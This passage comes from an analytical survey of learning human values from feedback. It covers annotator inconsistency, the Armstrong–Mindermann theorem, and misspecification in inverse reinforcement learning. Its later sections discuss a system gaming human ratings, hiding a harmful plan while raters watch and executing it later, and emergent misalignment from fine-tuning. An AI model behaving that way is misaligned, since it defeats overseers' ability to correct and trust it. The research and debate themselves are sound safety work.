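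One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor prompts may not be. Annotators gave one version 79.6 on average and the other 64.7, which suggests that many of them saw a real difference. Two prompts about finding security flaws in software are better evidence that individual annotators were inconsistent. Their averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. These differences largely cancelled out in the average.

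### Is a 75% choice rate a weak preference?

Economists often describe choice with random utility models, in which an option's value to a person varies around a stable average. On this view, an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on that preference. With β at 1, the average values of A and B differ by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, because the variation reflects different legitimate considerations. But they object that the model cannot distinguish such preferences from non-attitudes, or from labels that depend on irrelevant factors such as wording or presentation order.

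The reply works better for non-attitudes than this objection suggests, at least in comparisons. An annotator who guesses picks each answer about half the time, so the learner infers a gap of zero, which fairly represents having no preference. Guesses do harm when the learner pools them with firm choices, because they make a strong preference look weak, as the coin flips do in the running example. If half the labels are guesses and the other half reflect a firm preference for A, the labels favor A only 75% of the time.

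Labels that depend on something irrelevant are a more serious problem. Suppose an annotator with no opinion always picks the first answer, and A comes first in 75 of 100 comparisons. The learner again infers a gap of 1.10 in A's favour, although she has no preference. A developer can fix this by showing each answer first half the time, but can't as easily correct for an annotator who has no opinion and picks whichever answer sounds more confident to get through the task.

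Another objection is that more flexible noise models could account for all these inconsistencies by adding parameters for each annotator and item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models can help, but respond that different kinds of response need different remedies. A better noise model cannot recover a preference that someone doesn't have, and a confusing form needs rewriting. They also reject inattention as a full explanation, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent.

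Checking for consistency need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to detect very erratic answers on a rating scale but too few to distinguish a weak preference from no preference in comparisons. Over 20 repeats, an annotator who picks A with a 75% chance each time would match her earlier answers 12 or 13 times on average, while one who guesses would match 10 times on average. Either number typically varies by about two due to chance.

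### Whose answers a filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms. They scored each annotator's consistency by comparing the variance of their ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the variance of random sets of their ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

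This result came from simulations that drew five annotators for each prompt and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. A comparison with a randomly chosen half would show how much of the change is due to consistency and how much to the smaller pool.

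The measure of consistency is also questionable because it doesn't test whether people would give the same rating again. Someone who gives 10 to a mild privacy request and 90 to a serious one may appear less consistent than someone who rates every privacy prompt at about 90, even if she would give the same ratings next week. So the finding that less consistent people were more permissive doesn't show that their permissive ratings were less genuine.

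Removing those people would make the verdicts stricter by excluding a point of view. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency among 97 annotators, so the filter may not disproportionately remove any particular social group. But if the annotators are a representative sample whose votes are supposed to decide the verdicts, dropping some of them weakens the case for letting the votes decide. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid answers and say it is not yet known whether filtering would improve reward models.

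*PluriHarms* provides evidence that the disagreements are not just noise. Models predicted harm ratings better when they accounted for who was rating than when they modeled the consensus. Information about the rater would help little if the ratings were mostly guesses, although some of the improvement could come from people using the scale differently.

A filter based on true repeats would be fairer to minorities than one based on agreement with other people, which may remove annotators whose views are unusual but stable. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove outlying reward functions while keeping the remaining ones close to the annotators' overall shares. But if 10% of annotators disagreed with everyone else on every pair, a function that represented them would disagree with 90% of the labels, while the majority's function would disagree with only 10%. A rule that removed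 functions with more than five times the lowest possible disagreement would then remove the minority's function, even if those annotators were perfectly consistent.

Even a filter based on repeats can make the learned reward worse if the people with the most at stake answer less consistently. In the 60–40 case, suppose the filter removed half of the annotators who lose 3 from A and none of those who gain 1. A's share of the remaining labels would rise from 60% to 75%, although A would still lower the original group's average welfare by 0.6.

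## Whether behaviour alone can show the reason

Many of the tests described so far collect more behaviour. A researcher can mark the errors in the answers, repeat a pair or reword a question, and see whether the annotator's choices change. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even complete knowledge of what a person would do in every situation doesn't determine what she wants. These tests are informative only if the researcher also assumes something about how people turn their values into choices.

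In an article by the Future of Life Institute, the researcher Owain Evans imagines someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Her choice may reflect a bias, or she may value living for the moment.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what she wants, and the planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes. Her policy π is what she does in every situation, and a pair is compatible with it if p(R) = π. The Boltzmann formula with a given β is an example of a planner.

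Suppose the annotator always picks the confident answer, even though it always contains an error. At least five pairs fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What a system maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the answer that looks more accurate, and takes confidence as a sign of accuracy | Accuracy | Give correct answers |
| Rational: picks the answer with the highest reward | R, a reward for confidence | Give confident answers |
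| Anti-rational: picks the answer with the lowest reward | −R, a penalty for confidence | Give hedged answers, even when a confident one would be right |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her behaving exactly as she does now |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward and follows her policy | 0 for everything | Anything, because nothing is better than anything else |

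Now suppose the researcher marks the errors and she switches to the hedged answers. This suggests that she wanted accuracy all along, but her choices would also be rational under a different, odder reward that favours confidence when the errors are unmarked and accuracy when they are marked.

The general theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof pairs any reward function with an indifferent planner, which produces the person's policy whatever reward it receives. This ambiguity differs from those that researchers already knew about in inverse reinforcement learning. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can determine the reward function, except for its scale and an added constant, but more environments don't necessarily help if the person may be irrational.

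In Bayesian terms, the learner cannot calculate the probability of a label under a given reward function without a prior over planners:

P(label | R) = Σ P(label | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over every planner p. Suppose the learner considers only two planners, a Boltzmann planner with a β of 1 and its opposite with a β of −1, and two possible gaps, 1 in favour of the confident answer or 1 against it. If both planners are equally likely, the chance that she picks the confident answer is 0.5 × 73% + 0.5 × 27% = 50% whichever gap is true, so no number of labels will favour either gap.

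If the learner instead gives the ordinary planner a probability of 90% and treats the two gaps as equally likely, a long run of mostly confident choices moves the odds that she likes confidence towards 9 to 1. The odds never go higher, because the labels cannot determine the sign of β.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Some pairs in the table look contrived, and one might hope that a preference for simple explanations would eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. They compare the contrived pairs with the intended one, the pair that people would accept as a reasonable account of her wants and biases.

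In any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function produces her policy. The instruction to do this is short, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.

The contrived pairs come close to this minimum, because each takes only a few more lines of code than the policy. The indifferent planner is a function that ignores its input and returns the policy, paired with a reward of zero. The greedy planner is a loop that finds the action with the highest reward, paired with a reward function that returns 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise.

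The anti-rational pair, which changes the sign of the reward and reverses the planner, is a separate problem. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. The program for this pair is only about two minus signs longer than the program for the intended pair, however long that is, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes between what she wants and the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the contrived ones. One of their reasons is that a realistic planner has to specify the size of every bias. In the anchoring effect, an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and the planner would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that behaviour doesn't determine which parts of it are mistakes. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians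 explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't eliminate the indifferent planner, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because one of the two is trivial in each contrived pair. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude those pairs but allow others that divide the complexity more evenly.

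### What the result leaves open

The conjecture is the weakest step. If people's behaviour comes from wants and a method of pursuing them, the intended pair might be the shortest program for the policy. The contrived pairs would then be longer, because they would contain that program plus a few extra lines. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the intended pair is complex, but not that a simpler program would produce the same behaviour.

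The same construction works in physics, where someone could explain every event in the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists the events. Few people would conclude from this that a preference for simplicity is useless for finding physical laws. The comparison is imperfect, because a person may have no single reward function separate from the rest of her mind. The shortest program for her behaviour could have many parts, and people could disagree about which ones are wants. The problem of opposite signs also remains, because reversing both signs may add a few bits in one programming language and save a few in another, and that difference is not evidence about the person.

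The theorem assumes that the system already predicts the person perfectly. It doesn't imply that people have no preferences. It concerns only outward behaviour, so it leaves open whether looking at how someone reaches a decision would help.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only with the two remaining tens. She can match his bet (call) or fold. If she wants money, she may call because the cards make Bob's winning hand unlikely. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she may call because his confident manner suggests he has it. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could see that Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, we would conclude that she wants money. If we could see that she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below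 50%, we would conclude that she wants to lose.

We could reach these conclusions only if we knew that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" in her procedure really represented that chance. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives a case in which even a complete description isn't enough. A machine presses button 0 until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses button 1. The switch may have forced the machine to act against its wishes, freed it to do what it had always wanted, or changed what it wants. A machine this simple may want nothing, but the same question arises about a person whose habits change after an illness or a persuasive advertisement.

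### Borrowing assumptions from human judgement

People infer each other's wants all the time, and their conclusions often agree. For example, *Humans interpreting humans* points out that if someone turns red, shouts at you and punches you, almost everyone would conclude that they are angry with you. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner cannot derive these assumptions from observation alone, but designers could build them in.

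Many of these assumptions concern what should not affect a choice. *Normative assumptions* notes that nobody thinks it irrational to prefer cereal in the morning and curry at lunch, because the time of day is a good reason to choose differently. Hearing an irrelevant number is not a good reason to offer less for something, so we call anchoring a bias. Most people would also agree that an annotator's choice shouldn't depend on which answer appears first. A learner can therefore treat an effect of order as an error. People are less likely to agree about whether a confident tone should matter, so these assumptions help less with the case that first raised the problem.

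Designers may not have to write every assumption by hand. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a system which already understood human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. A language model trained on human writing might supply many of the same assumptions.

One objection to learning assumptions from how people interpret each other is that the same problem remains, because those interpretations are also behaviour and many explanations will fit them equally well. A defender can reply that the work would be worth doing because the same assumptions would help the learner interpret everyone, but that doesn't make the assumptions easier to identify.

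The learner would also inherit people's mistakes. If most onlookers would take the 70 confident choices as evidence that the annotator likes confidence, a learner that copied their judgement would misjudge an annotator who had missed the errors. Armstrong accepts in *Is my result wrong* that human empathy works well only in typical situations and differs somewhat between people and cultures. It would be less reliable for people who had altered their own minds, or for AI systems. He concludes that the theorem is correct, but that people can still infer preferences from behaviour given the assumptions they share.

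A more basic objection is that there may be no single intended pair to find. *Humans aren't agents* compares people to a thermostat that seems to want the whole house at a certain temperature. If someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat doesn't try to unblock them, and it now seems to want only the lower floor at that temperature. Each description is a useful simplification in one environment, not the thermostat's true goal. Likewise, a person might seem to want fresh fruit where there is no junk food, but Doritos in a modern shop. The post concludes that a learner can at best adopt the kind of story people tell about their own desires, and that such stories may fail in unfamiliar situations.

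Unlike a thermostat, a person can think about which of her desires she endorses, and a good model of her must include that ability. Her values can also be stable even if her preferences vary with the situation. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* gives the example of leaving a party early, which is usually acceptable but not at your sister's bachelorette party. A reward function can account for the occasion, as long as the learner knows which of its features matter.

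### Learning biases instead of assuming them

Designers might prefer to learn the planner from data, since a wrong assumption about a bias can be worse than none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late because she underestimated how long the work would take. A learner that wrongly explains this by short-sightedness might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so she can enjoy writing it again.

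Shah and colleagues represented the planner as a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and outputs a policy. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This lets the learner pool evidence across tasks, but it doesn't rule out the anti-rational pair, which also fits every task. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, Shah agreed that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell perfect behaviour under one reward function from the worst possible behaviour under its opposite.

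They therefore tested two methods, each with an extra assumption. The first assumes that the learner knows the person's rewards on some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, then keeps the planner fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour on the other tasks. The second needs no known rewards but assumes people are close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses it to make an initial estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

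They tested both on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that gave or took away reward. The six kinds of people were an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, one that was overconfident about where its moves would take it, one that was underconfident about this, and two that gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Of these last two, the naive kind didn't expect to be tempted by a small reward on the way to a large one, while the sophisticated kind took a longer and riskier path to avoid the temptation. Each of the six also had a version that made random errors.

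For each method, the researchers made plans using the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward those plans earned. The table shows the average share for the six simulated people of each type.

| Method | People without random errors | People with random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes people are optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann errors | 75% | 85% | 80% |
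| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned planner, no known rewards or near-optimal start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumes people are nearly optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Without known rewards or a near-optimal start, the learner recovered almost nothing useful, as we would expect from the theorem. With either, learning the planner did better on average than assuming that people were optimal or followed the Boltzmann formula. Knowing some rewards helped most with noisy people who overvalued immediate rewards. For the naive ones among them, learning the planner from some known rewards earned 98.5% of the maximum, compared with 77.3% under the Boltzmann assumption.

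Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss from using a neural network to plan is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. When the simulated people made no random errors, an exact planner earned about nine points more than either learned planner, even though most of these people had a bias that it ignored. But this advantage disappeared when people made random errors, so the conclusion holds only for some of the simulated people. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about bias.

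Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, far more than one annotator could give. The researchers also acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. A planner learned from how someone answers factual questions might not apply when that person judges advice.

### What additional evidence can distinguish

The time an annotator takes, the reasons she gives and a second kind of feedback are all behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too. They help only when the learner can also assume how they relate to what she wants.

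Tasks with known rewards show how she plans. Suppose a researcher gives her questions with known answers and tells her to pick the accurate response, and she still picks the confident one 70 times out of 100. She probably can't see the errors, so her earlier choices are weak evidence of how much she values accuracy. This result alone would also fit someone trying to get the questions wrong, but that explanation would be implausible if she answered a few easy questions correctly. As in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase, the researcher still has to assume that she pursues an assigned goal the same way she pursues her own.

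A person's bias can make her behaviour more informative if the learner knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* describes someone choosing a path near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But a learner that didn't know she was optimistic might infer that she doesn't mind falling in.

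Collecting several types of feedback can reveal a bias that affects only one of them. For example, the annotator might pick confident answers in comparisons but write careful, hedged answers when asked for her own. If both come from the same values, at least one is misleading. The learner then needs a reason to trust one more than the other, perhaps that she had time to check her facts while writing. A false belief that affected both types of feedback would not produce a mismatch.

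Response times can help separate how strongly a rater prefers an answer from how carefully she chooses. She might pick the confident answer 70% of the time because her preference is weak and she thinks carefully, or because it is strong and she answers hastily. In a simple drift-diffusion model, doubling the reward gap and halving the amount of evidence she waits for leaves the 70% unchanged but cuts her average response time to a quarter. Response times don't show which answer she wants, because an anti-rational person with the opposite tastes would take just as long. They also don't show whether she was right about the facts, since someone who is sure of a false belief may answer quickly.

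A person's stated reasons for her feedback can distinguish explanations that predict the same choices and response times. She might say that she likes confident answers, that she thinks users need them, or that she expects them to be correct. To use her answer, the learner has to assume that she is honest and knows why she chose as she did. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

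## What a wrong explanation does to the learned values

No feedback model will be exactly right, so the practical question is whether a roughly correct one leads to roughly correct values. Some mistakes clearly do less harm than others. Taking a teacher's behaviour literally does less harm than assuming someone is teaching when they aren't, and underestimating β usually does less harm than overestimating it. Researchers have also looked for general results about which mistakes still allow a learner to infer roughly correct values.

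### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) suppose that a planner g turns a person's true reward function R* into behaviour, while the learner assumes a different planner f. The learner then infers a reward function R′ such that f(R′) = g(R*). The assumed model is robust to this mistake if R′ is always close enough to R*.

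The work uses two standards for how close the learned reward R′ must be to the true reward R*. The weaker standard requires them to have the same best policies, while the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), a summary of the work, explains that the stronger standard may suit cases where a system can't find the best policy, as in most complex environments.

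The table shows their results for three common models. The optimality model assumes that people always take a best action. The Boltzmann model here scores each action by the total reward it leads to if everything afterwards goes as well as possible. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping their choices random.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
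|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and even a correct model doesn't determine the ranking |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong α only |

A learner can identify the best answer and still choose wrongly when it can't reliably give that answer. Suppose three answers are worth 3, 2 and 0 to an annotator, who picks them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. No β produces those percentages from those rewards. A learner that assumes a β of 1 infers rewards of about 0.92, 0.41 and 0, so it still identifies the best answer. But suppose the system must either always give the second answer, or give the first half the time and the third half the time. Always giving the second is better, with an average true reward of 2 against 1.5, but the learned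 rewards favour the gamble, with an average of 0.46 against 0.41.

The Boltzmann result supports the assumption of noisy rationality, because an annotator's mistakes can take almost any form as long as she still chooses the best option most often. The result doesn't apply when she overlooks errors in the worse answer, because she then chooses that answer most often.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose someone can take a reward of 1 now or wait two steps for a reward of 3. If she halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, the later reward is worth 0.75 to her now, so she usually takes the 1. A learner that assumes she barely discounts the future will infer that the later reward is worth less than about 1. A system that acts for her and barely discounts the future would then never wait for it. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because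 designers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They prove a similar result for mistakes about how actions change the world.

The discount result doesn't apply when actions have no effect on what happens next, so it matters less for single chatbot answers than for robots. The theorems also assume unlimited data and treat even a slight difference in the best policies as a failure. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to lead to similar policies, but they leave that case to later work.

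### Small errors in the model of the person

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how the size of a mistake in the human model affects the error in the learned reward. They measure the mistake by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and grows as its predictions get worse. If a model predicts 10 confident choices in 100 and the annotator makes 70, the divergence is about 1.

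Their first result is that a learner's estimate of what someone values can be almost as wrong as possible, even when the learner's formula describes her behaviour closely. Imagine someone who can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and a learner that wants to know whether she likes low or high settings. She chooses exactly 1, so a learner using the Boltzmann formula infers that she likes high settings. But perhaps she likes low settings and is strangely drawn to settings very close to 1. If that range is narrow enough, she will hardly ever choose a setting in it, and her behaviour as a whole will barely differ from what the formula predicts for someone who likes low settings. Her choice of 1 is still typical of her in the sense that she is more likely to choose a setting in that range than in any other range of the same width.

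Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, one can construct such a person for any dataset, however small the allowed divergence. They don't expect to find such a person in practice, because her weakness would have to fall on exactly the actions the learner happened to observe.

Their second result is a guarantee. If θ stands for the numbers that define the reward function, then under certain conditions

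average of (learned θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The constant c reflects how sharply behaviour distinguishes one θ from another. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so a more accurate model of people gives a tighter guarantee. The main condition is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once a rise in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise can't make it attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid that breaks the condition, because moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

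The guarantee can also be very loose. For a person with false beliefs about how the world works, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to

2 × number of actions × largest reward × error in beliefs / (1 − γ)²

In the paper's grid worlds, people have five possible actions, the goal is worth 3 and γ is 0.98. If someone thinks that 25% of moves go astray when 30% do, the error in beliefs is 0.1 and the limit on the divergence is 7,500. A divergence of 1 is already large, so we can learn little about the actual error from this limit.

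The experiments are more reassuring than the formula, because in every case a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward. In the grid worlds, simulated people walked past lava towards a distant goal or stopped at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Some were overconfident in their control and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, the learner had to infer the landing pad's position. Some simulated players misjudged the engines and others were still learning.

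Ten real people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate them, then moved the learner's assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation. The inferred position improved as the model got closer. But the learner had to find only one unknown number in each experiment and, unlike someone modelling annotators, the researchers knew which direction led to the right model.

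Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward. Suppose one reward function gives A 0.001 and B nothing, while another gives B 0.001 and A nothing. The two are almost identical numerically but lead to opposite choices. If B gets nothing, changing A's reward from 1 to 1,000 makes a large numerical difference but doesn't change the choice. Their own measure ignores differences that never affect how policies compare, and rescales both reward functions to the same size. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they are exact opposites.

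Skalse and Abate use this measure to conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, and for leaving it unclear when log-concavity holds. The two papers don't contradict each other, since Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues accept one that holds only under certain conditions. Which result matters more depends on the mistakes people actually make, and ten Lunar Lander players provide little evidence of what those mistakes are.

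The explanation that best predicts a person's behaviour can still be wrong. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. The explanation that she enjoys boredom predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. An explanation that identifies her goal but gets two of the days wrong is correct only 98% of the time, so a designer who compared predictions would choose the first.

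In their other example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random errors is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, the learner attributes the whole sequence to random error and returns roughly to its initial estimate. A learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

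*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) bounds the regret from imperfect feedback when its total departure from the true preferences stays within a fixed limit. This guarantee is useful only if the limit is realistic, and the total departure grows with each label when an annotator misses every hidden error.

### Options the person never considered

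The learner can also be wrong about what the person could have done instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices. If a robot assumes that she also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts, it infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

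They tested such mistakes in four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. In each run, a simulated person chose the best route on her list, and the robot interpreted the choice using a different list. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average compared with one that used her list. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| The robot's list | Where the best route appears | Average reward lost |
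|---|---|---|
| Partly overlaps with hers | On the robot's list only | 2.06 |
| Contains hers and more | On the robot's list only | 0.23 |
| Partly overlaps with hers | On both lists | −0.001 |
| Contains only part of hers | On both lists | 0.04 |
| Contains hers and more | On both lists | −0.04 |

The first row includes the worst result, a loss of 24.7. In one example of this kind, the person could choose only between two bad routes, so she took the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't know about the other bad route and assumed that she could have taken shorter routes with less lava. Because her choice was the worst on the robot's list, the robot inferred that she wanted long routes and plenty of lava, the opposite of what she wanted.

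The last two rows show why other mistakes can be harmless. Suppose a diner chooses soup over curry, and a robot wrongly believes that salad was also on the menu. The robot infers that she prefers soup to salad, which may be true even though she never chose between them. If salad was on the menu and the robot doesn't know it, the robot learns less than it could have. Freedman and colleagues prove that these gains and losses cancel out exactly on average if the person would choose the same thing from the real list of options and the list the robot believes in, and if mistaking one list for another is as likely as the reverse.

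They suggest erring towards a long list, since that makes the most harmful kind of mistake less likely. But the peanut error comes from a list that is too long, so this advice makes that error more likely when people overlook the option they would have liked best. Realistic oversights can also do damage. In a fifth grid, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so missed one that avoided the lava, and the robot lost 0.67.

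An annotator comparing two answers sees both, so this kind of mistake mainly affects demonstrations and corrections. But an annotator who can't tell that the hedged answer is correct is in much the same position as the shopper, who had the better option in front of her but couldn't judge it on its merits.

### The argument from predictable errors

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even a learner that predicted people perfectly would be dangerous. This argument is point 20 of his List of Lethalities. The online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes the point in full and debates it.

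Yudkowsky claims that raters make systematic errors, regular enough to describe compactly. The best predictor of their ratings must therefore predict these errors too, including the high scores raters give to cases that fool them. A stronger learner will find these patterns, though a weak one may miss them. If it then maximises the ratings, it will seek out cases where the ratings don't match the raters' values. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters. A better learning algorithm would not remove the problem, because the errors come from the raters.

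The milder part of this argument already applies to the annotator who takes confidence as a sign of accuracy. Suppose confident answers to the questions she labels are correct 80% of the time and hedged ones 60%. If the chatbot initially gives both kinds of answer equally often, training on her 70 confident choices with τ at 1 makes it confident 70% of the time and raises its accuracy from 70% to 74%.

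Now suppose people start asking harder questions, on which confident answers are correct only 40% of the time and hedged ones still 60%. The same training now lowers accuracy from 50% to 46%. Stronger training, with τ at 0.1, lowers it to about 40%, because the chatbot is then confident almost every time. On the original questions, that stronger training would have raised accuracy to about 80%. Optimisation therefore increases both the learned reward's benefit where the annotator's rule of thumb works and its harm where the rule fails.

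*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a general version of this result by dividing the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. Training itself can also cause the change in circumstances. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training changes which answers the model gives, so the reward model must score answers unlike those it learned from.

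### Replies to the argument

In the dialogue, a sceptic asks why slightly wrong ratings should be catastrophic, when we might only lose some value in a few places. The defender agrees that an approximation is harmless if it is about right everywhere, but thinks human ratings are far from what people want in many situations. For example, queues may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of someone's memory of it.

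Systematic errors alone do not establish the defender's conclusion. Suppose an answer's rating is its value plus an error, and that across all possible answers the two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Among answers with a given above-average rating, value then accounts for an average of 80% of the excess over the mean rating, so a system that searches harder for high ratings will keep finding better answers. This changes if a few answers have enormous errors, because an extensive search will eventually find them. The defender's argument therefore depends on the system being able to find answers with extreme errors, which becomes more plausible as it gains the ability to deceive or control its raters.

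The sceptic also suggests that a huge number of examples, such as picnics, camping trips and films with friends, could specify a good enough concept of happiness. The defender accepts that an AI system would probably acquire such a concept, even without labels, but doubts that it would pursue happiness, because the system gets more reward by pursuing ratings wherever the two differ in training. This argument is weaker if those differences are rare. The defender also concedes that Yudkowsky's point describes what would happen if a system optimised hard for ratings, but doesn't show that training on ratings would produce such a system.

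The sceptic's best reply is that raters would give terrible scores to any plan to lock them into suits that press the approval button. The defender answers that a system with a detailed model of its training could avoid the plan in a simulation, because the real raters are watching, and carry it out once it could reach those raters. For the sceptic to be right, the system must generalise from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to respecting people's bodies, without generalising further to pursuing the rating process that produced those lessons. Neither side offers experiments showing where generalisation would stop.

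One could object that if the errors are as regular and compactly describable as Yudkowsky assumes, a learner could describe them and subtract them, as Lang and Forré hope to do with belief models. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the case where feedback is wrong only in some situations and two candidate reward functions differ only in those situations. It finds that a limited amount of extra structure removes the resulting limits on learning. But the learner can't get that structure from behaviour alone, because behaviour doesn't show which regularities are errors and which are values.

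*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistically robust training method that needs a correct model of either people's preferences or the policy that training starts from, but not both. This can protect the learner when the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices badly. It doesn't help when the learner predicts the choices well but the choices themselves are mistaken.

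### When training data implies a reason

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became more likely to promote anti-human views in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect was weaker when the training data presented the insecure code in an educational context, which suggests that the apparent reason for the code affected what the models learned.

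Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this idea in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They added an instruction that accounted for the unwanted behaviour to the training data, then removed the instruction before testing. In a simple case, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and used them in other conversations. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

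In another case, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on them without an added instruction later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably used French.

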